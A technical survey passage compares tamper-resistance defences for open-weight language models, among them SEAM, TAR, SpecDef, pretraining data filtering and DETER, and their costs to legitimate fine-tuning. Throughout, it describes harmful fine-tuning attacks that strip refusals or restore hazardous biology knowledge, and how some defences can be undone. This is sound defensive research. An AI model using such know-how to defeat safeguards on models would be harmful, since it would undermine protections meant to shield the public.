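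The version of BECON for open-weight models lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on MMLU, 4.6 on easy science questions and 3.7 on a common-sense test, and raised it by 3.6 on a test of truthfulness. After benign fine-tuning, accuracy with BECON was 93.5% on film reviews, compared with 93.9% without it; 88.5% on news topics, compared with 84.1%; and 16.0% on maths, compared with 18.2%. According to the paper, BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

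### Perturbations at right angles to the harmful gradient

Some defences disturb a model slightly during safety training, so that it learns to keep refusing after a small change. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS* that the usual disturbances often conflict with harmful gradients and can help the model pick up the harmful behaviour they are meant to prevent. OASIS uses the same kind of projection as PCGrad to remove the part of each disturbance that lies along the harmful gradient. The model then learns to refuse under the remaining disturbance, which, if small, leaves the harmful loss unchanged to first order. OASIS also concentrates the training on layers it identifies as important for safety.

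OASIS and SEAM are described in similar vocabulary but work quite differently. OASIS keeps a temporary perturbation at right angles to the harmful gradient during safety training, while SEAM changes the angle between two gradients that a later user will encounter. The OASIS projection does not make harmful training damage the model's general ability.

Across four language models and three tasks (film reviews, maths and news topics), Tang and colleagues report stable task performance and harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defences. The method is meant for fine-tuning services, so the reduction in harmful scores may not carry over to open-weight models, which an attacker can train on harmful data alone.

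### Legitimate work close to harmful topics

Later tests broke some of these safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also calls for future methods to balance removing harmful capabilities against damaging benign ones. This balance is hardest to achieve for benign tasks that resemble harmful ones. SEAM, for example, ties the harmful loss to structure that the model needs for everything else, and a dataset for toxicology may share much of that structure with a dataset for poisoning people.

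Suppose the capability gradient is (1, 0) and SEAM has turned the harmful gradient to (−0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is −0.6. A hospital fine-tunes the model on poisoning cases, and a share w of its task gradient resembles the harmful gradient while the rest resembles the capability gradient. The inner product of the task gradient with the capability gradient is

(1 − w) − 0.6w

which becomes negative when w exceeds 0.625. Beyond that point, a small step on the hospital's data damages the model's general ability. For a cosine of −k, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). It falls from 0.91 at a cosine of −0.1 to 0.5 at −1, so making the trap stronger also makes it easier for legitimate users to fall into.

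Condition-number immunisation has the same problem. The earlier example could include a third task that is legitimate but has inputs more like the harmful task's, with 1 and 4 on the diagonal of K. Multiplying the second feature by 3 changes these entries to 1 and 36, so the legitimate task's condition number rises from 4 to 36. This happens because θ changes every task whose inputs vary in those directions, regardless of the task's purpose.

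In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky. Its general score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and its refusals of safe requests on a separate test fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 90% for the original model after the same training. These results are encouraging, but the training used LoRA. In other tests, even openly harmful training with LoRA lowered the general score by only a few points, so this experiment can't rule out that harmless data could trigger the trap. The requests were also harmless questions with alarming wording, not real technical work on a dangerous subject.

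A second result suggests that small amounts of harmful material do little damage. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the SEAM model's general score stayed at 50.8%. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a share of 0.2 is well below the threshold for any cosine. A user whose data contains a few bad examples would probably not notice. A user who triggered a collapse could download the original weights again but would lose the training run. The collapsed model would be hard to repair. After 50 passes over 10,000 Alpaca examples, one such model's general score rose only from 24.5% to 25.5%.

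Two other findings are more worrying for legitimate users. Wang and colleagues built one SEAM model from only the first seven of their dataset's 14 categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. Harmfulness never rose above 11.7%, and under the strongest attack the general score fell to 26.6%. They also replaced Alpaca with a set of maths problems, and harmful training still destroyed general ability. The trap can therefore be triggered by, and can damage, much more than the examples used to build it cover. This helps block harmful training on new topics, but it leaves developers little control over how far the trap extends.

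The published evaluations of TAR don't measure its effect on the legitimate topics closest to the hazardous ones. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded subjects related to each hazardous topic from their measure of general knowledge, so the drop from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment doesn't reflect any change in ordinary biology knowledge. They tested trainability on economics, which is far from all three hazardous topics. Training a TAR model and an unprotected one on an undergraduate biology course would be a harder test.

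When a TAR model resists an attack, its general knowledge is also low afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable when the user is an attacker, but they warn that benign users would have to keep hazardous material out of their fine-tuning data or end up with a poor model. That may be difficult, since even specialists can't always tell hazardous text from ordinary text. In the first release of TAR, the instruction data meant to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of hazardous content, and they had to clean it and retrain their models.

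## Trade-offs across tamper-resistance methods

The published drawbacks of TAR and SEAM are hard to compare because their developers tested different things. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR caused a large drop in general knowledge, but they trained their protected models on only one harmless subject. Wang and colleagues reported small drops for SEAM and results on many benign tasks, but only for their main model. Assessing the trade-offs of tamper resistance fairly requires measuring at least what the model can do on release, how well it can be trained on benign tasks, and how well it resists harmful training.

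### Why two measurements are not enough

The models in this table are invented, and all the figures are percentages.

| Invented model | General score on release | Score on a new legitimate task after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| K | 69 | 62 | 15 |
| L | 55 | 90 | 15 |
| M | 69 | 90 | 80 |

K is the best of the protected models on the general score and resistance, since L and M are each worse on one of these measures and no better on the other. L is clearly best on trainability and resistance, and M on the general score and trainability. No protected model matches or beats another on all three measures. K would suit a user who wants to run the model as it is, and L would suit one who always fine-tunes for a narrow task.

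Hossain and colleagues found a real case like L, though without L's resistance. It involved a defence called T-Vaccine. T-Vaccine's developers had measured how much it harmed performance by fine-tuning protected models on ordinary tasks and testing them on those tasks. Hossain's group applied T-Vaccine to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model before any fine-tuning. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08, and it often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Testing the model only after fine-tuning would have missed these failures.

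### Harmfulness and capability in TamperBench

TamperBench covers two of the three axes. Hossain and colleagues used it on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. They tampered with each model in nine ways, ranging from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 settings for each. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model answered and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each kind of tampering, they kept the most harmful version whose MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10%.

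All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Some had little safety to lose. For example, Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models were no safer.

The hardened model trained with CRL kept its MMLU-Pro score, but its worst-case harmfulness was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. The TAR model's was lower, at 0.76, but that model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack.

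Even TAR's modest gain is hard to interpret. Because the limit on lost capability is relative, an attacked TAR model qualified with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.16, while an attacked ordinary model needed about 0.40. A weaker model probably also gives less specific and convincing answers, which lowers its harmfulness score. It would be more useful to compare TAR with an unprotected model that is equally weak. If the two were equally harmful after an attack, the developer could have got the same protection by releasing that unprotected model instead. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With a different automated judge, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the ordinary model.

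Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the unprotected level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and another defence, CTRL, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 but provided very little resistance, with average harmfulness still at least 0.70.

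CTRL, which rewrites its training data to make it safer, may not itself have caused that loss in capability. When Hossain's group fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data mixture without the rewriting, its MMLU-Pro score was even lower, at 0.03. The data or the training settings must therefore have caused most of the loss.

Better settings can also reduce the capability loss that defences cause. Hossain's group tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, and the loss shrank in five of six cases. One defence, Booster, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its original settings and by 8 points after tuning. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster also cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with any settings.

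### How quickly hazardous knowledge returns

TamperBench mostly tests refusals. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead compared how quickly models regain hazardous knowledge of biology. They further trained eleven protected models and an ordinary Llama model at several intensities, and counted the steps, up to 510, until each model answered 60% of a set of WMDP questions correctly.

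| Model | Steps with the gentlest training | Steps with the fastest training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 10 |
| Nine models protected after pretraining, including TAR | 120 to 510 | 20 to 66 |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | Not reported | 126 |
| SpecDef, the method from Rosati and colleagues | Collapsed after 10 | Collapsed after 10 |

Resistance depended heavily on the intensity of training. With the gentlest training, seven of the nine models protected after pretraining reached the 510-step limit without scoring 60%, and they would have looked strongly resistant if this had been the only test. With the fastest training, TAR lasted longest of the nine, at 66 steps, which is more than six times as long as the ordinary model but still a very short training run.

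Only SpecDef models lost general quality during this further training, as measured by a doubling of perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text). They had worked normally on release. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence, as Wang and colleagues do for SEAM. The perplexity measure doesn't capture quality that models lost before release under the other methods, so this comparison leaves out TAR's loss of general knowledge.

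The figure for the filtered model needs the most caution. It is a different kind of model from the others, and the comparison doesn't include an unfiltered version of it. It also answered 40.8% of the questions correctly at the start, although its developers had tried to keep the relevant knowledge out. Multiple-choice questions can reward guessing, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions.

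### Slowing all training through curvature

Like condition-number immunisation, SpecDef relies on sharp curvature in one direction to force small steps in every direction, because the learning rate has to stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss.

A model with three weights shows how this can happen without changing what the model does. Let the loss be

½(ab − 1)² + ½(c − 1)²

where a and b act like two consecutive layers, so that only their product affects the output, and c is something the model still has to learn. Suppose training starts from a = b = 1 and c = 0. The largest curvature is 2, so the learning rate must be below 1, or small errors in a and b will grow with every step. With a learning rate of 0.5, c covers half of the remaining distance at each step and is 99% of the way there after seven.

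Suppose the developer changes a to 100 and b to 0.01. Their product is still 1, so the output is the same, but the largest curvature is now 10,000 and the learning rate must be below 0.0002. With a learning rate of 0.0001, c needs about 46,000 steps to cover the same distance.

Rosati and colleagues proved that something similar holds in deep networks. The largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well their main directions align with those of the matrix. If the directions don't align at all, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. SpecDef therefore inflates multiple singular values, typically 25 in each of five layers. It also inserts a new layer beside each altered one to cancel the change. With inflation factors of up to a billion, scores on four general benchmarks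 changed by at most one percentage point.

In practice, SpecDef models tend to break rather than learn slowly. Learning rates small enough to be stable are too small to have an effect at normal numerical precision, and larger ones ruin the model. The inflation has to be large because a small amount can make training faster with modern optimisers.

SpecDef therefore resembles model K. In the three-weight example, c could be knowledge of poisons or of tax law, and the limit on the learning rate would be the same. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef prevents training on all kinds of data, and suggest that future work might restrict the effect to particular kinds. They also prove that an attacker who understands a broad class of such defences can undo them with a modest overhead that grows in proportion to the model's size. They recommend SpecDef for preventing accidents, such as a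 user removing refusals by mistake, but not for stopping determined attackers.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure some drawbacks for people who never train the model. The inserted layers make the model bigger, and applying SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters increased its size to 876 million. Rosati's group also found that the model immediately became unstable when the altered weights were stored at lower precision, which many legitimate users do to run a model on cheaper hardware.

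### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all alter a model that has already been pretrained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning hazardous biology during pretraining. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data.

Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialised words. A small language model then determines which of these to remove. In the strongest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final, higher-quality training stage. They repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering with both stages took less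 than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, which they measured with tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge excluding biology. The models trained on filtered data still did poorly on questions about hazardous biology after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. This is over ten times the resistance of the comparison methods, which were applied after pretraining. To make guessing harder, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested models without showing them the options.

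Rosati and colleagues measured 126 steps for the same filtered model, which seems to contradict this. But they trained the model on questions like those in the test, while O'Brien's group trained it on scientific text. Training on such questions can raise a model's score without teaching it much biology, and Rosati's group also used the version of the test whose answers are easier to guess. The two results probably measure different things, and neither reliably measures how quickly a model becomes dangerous.

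The protection from filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking. The experiment tested only whether protection survives ordinary training, so it provides little evidence about how well filtered models learn new benign tasks.

The main limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so the two defences complement each other, but attacks could still overcome the two together. Filtering also suits only harms that depend on specialised knowledge, so it is a poor defence against harms such as threatening letters.

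In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question how much of the resistance comes from the missing knowledge. They argue that the speed of relearning depends partly on how a model's weights represent what it does. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds, as in the three-weight example. In short training runs on O'Brien's models, such differences were enough to remove or even reverse the filtered model's advantage.

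Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' simplest theoretical example is a model with a single weight, a, that predicts ax, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. If a is 0, the prediction is 0 whatever x is. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1, which is always correct. A model can therefore be released with no information about the answer and still learn it in one step. They conclude that filtering may slow an attacker, but that missing information alone can't guarantee it. Their runs on the filtered model used 293 steps and three repeats, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

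### Where filtering moves the cost

Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data avoids one kind of gradient conflict. A developer who removes knowledge after pretraining has to raise the loss on hazardous text by changing weights that other abilities also use. If the model never trained on that text, no earlier step lowered its loss directly, so no later step has to raise it. But the filtered documents would also have taught the model other things, so filtering makes the model weaker, mainly on nearby subjects.

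How much useful text is lost depends on the filter. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. It catches nearly all the target documents, but 56 of every 100 documents it flags are not targets. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes training the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a known set of weights, which the developer can then delete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

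*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured the effect on a neighbouring subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and biology as the subject to protect. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and pretrained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Their method, also called DETER, adds a step that raises the loss on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows results for the largest models. Each change in loss is relative to a model trained on unfiltered data, and a higher loss means worse performance. The last column gives the amount of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model did.

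| Method | General text | Biology exam answers | Medical exam answers | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Document filtering slightly improved the prediction of general text, so a developer who measured only that would miss the damage to biology. The loss on biology answers rose about a third as much as the loss on medical answers, the intended target. Token filtering raised both losses more, in about the same proportion. In the smallest models, document filtering raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical text, so filtering can harm a neighbouring subject more than its target.

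DETER required about 20 times as much medical text as document filtering alone, with a fairly small extra loss in biology. This is encouraging evidence that a better method can improve the trade-off. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing benefit from adding deliberately false documents about hazardous biology to the training data.

But active suppression brings gradient conflict back. At the smallest model size, Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppression without filtering, so ordinary training taught medicine while the extra steps worked against it. This still made medicine harder to learn, but it reduced general ability more for the same resistance. Restricting suppression to the medical tokens in each document harmed biology less but also gave less resistance. Stronger suppression helped at first, then mostly damaged general ability.

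All these figures are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as much text as a few hundred research papers, and 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The measure may understate the protection, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style. On medical exam questions, the two largest DETER models still scored lower than the filtered ones at the end of fine-tuning. The gap between DETER and filtering grew with model size, but nobody knows whether this trend continues beyond 1 billion parameters or applies to hazardous knowledge.

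### What a tax figure can tell a developer

A method's capability loss is informative only alongside the resistance the method provides. CRL's loss is near zero and smaller than TAR's, but CRL barely changed the result of a malicious attack. SpecDef's loss is also near zero, but that figure doesn't account for the legitimate training that the method prevents. T-Vaccine and CTRL show that a large loss doesn't indicate strong protection either.

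As with ordinary safety training, the performance loss measured for a tamper-resistance method is only an upper bound on the unavoidable loss. Tuning Booster reduced its loss considerably, so a large measured loss doesn't show that resistance inherently requires one. To isolate the loss caused by resistance itself, developers would need to compare each protected model with a version trained on the same data without the defence, and with an unprotected model of equal capability.

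Some loss of benign trainability may be unavoidable when legitimate and harmful users need the same knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested resistance with scientific literature that a virologist might also use to build a research assistant. *DETER* measures resistance as the amount of medical text a hospital would need to teach the model medicine. No choice of starting weights can both help these users and block attackers who train on the same text, so developers should measure trainability on the legitimate subjects closest to the hazard.
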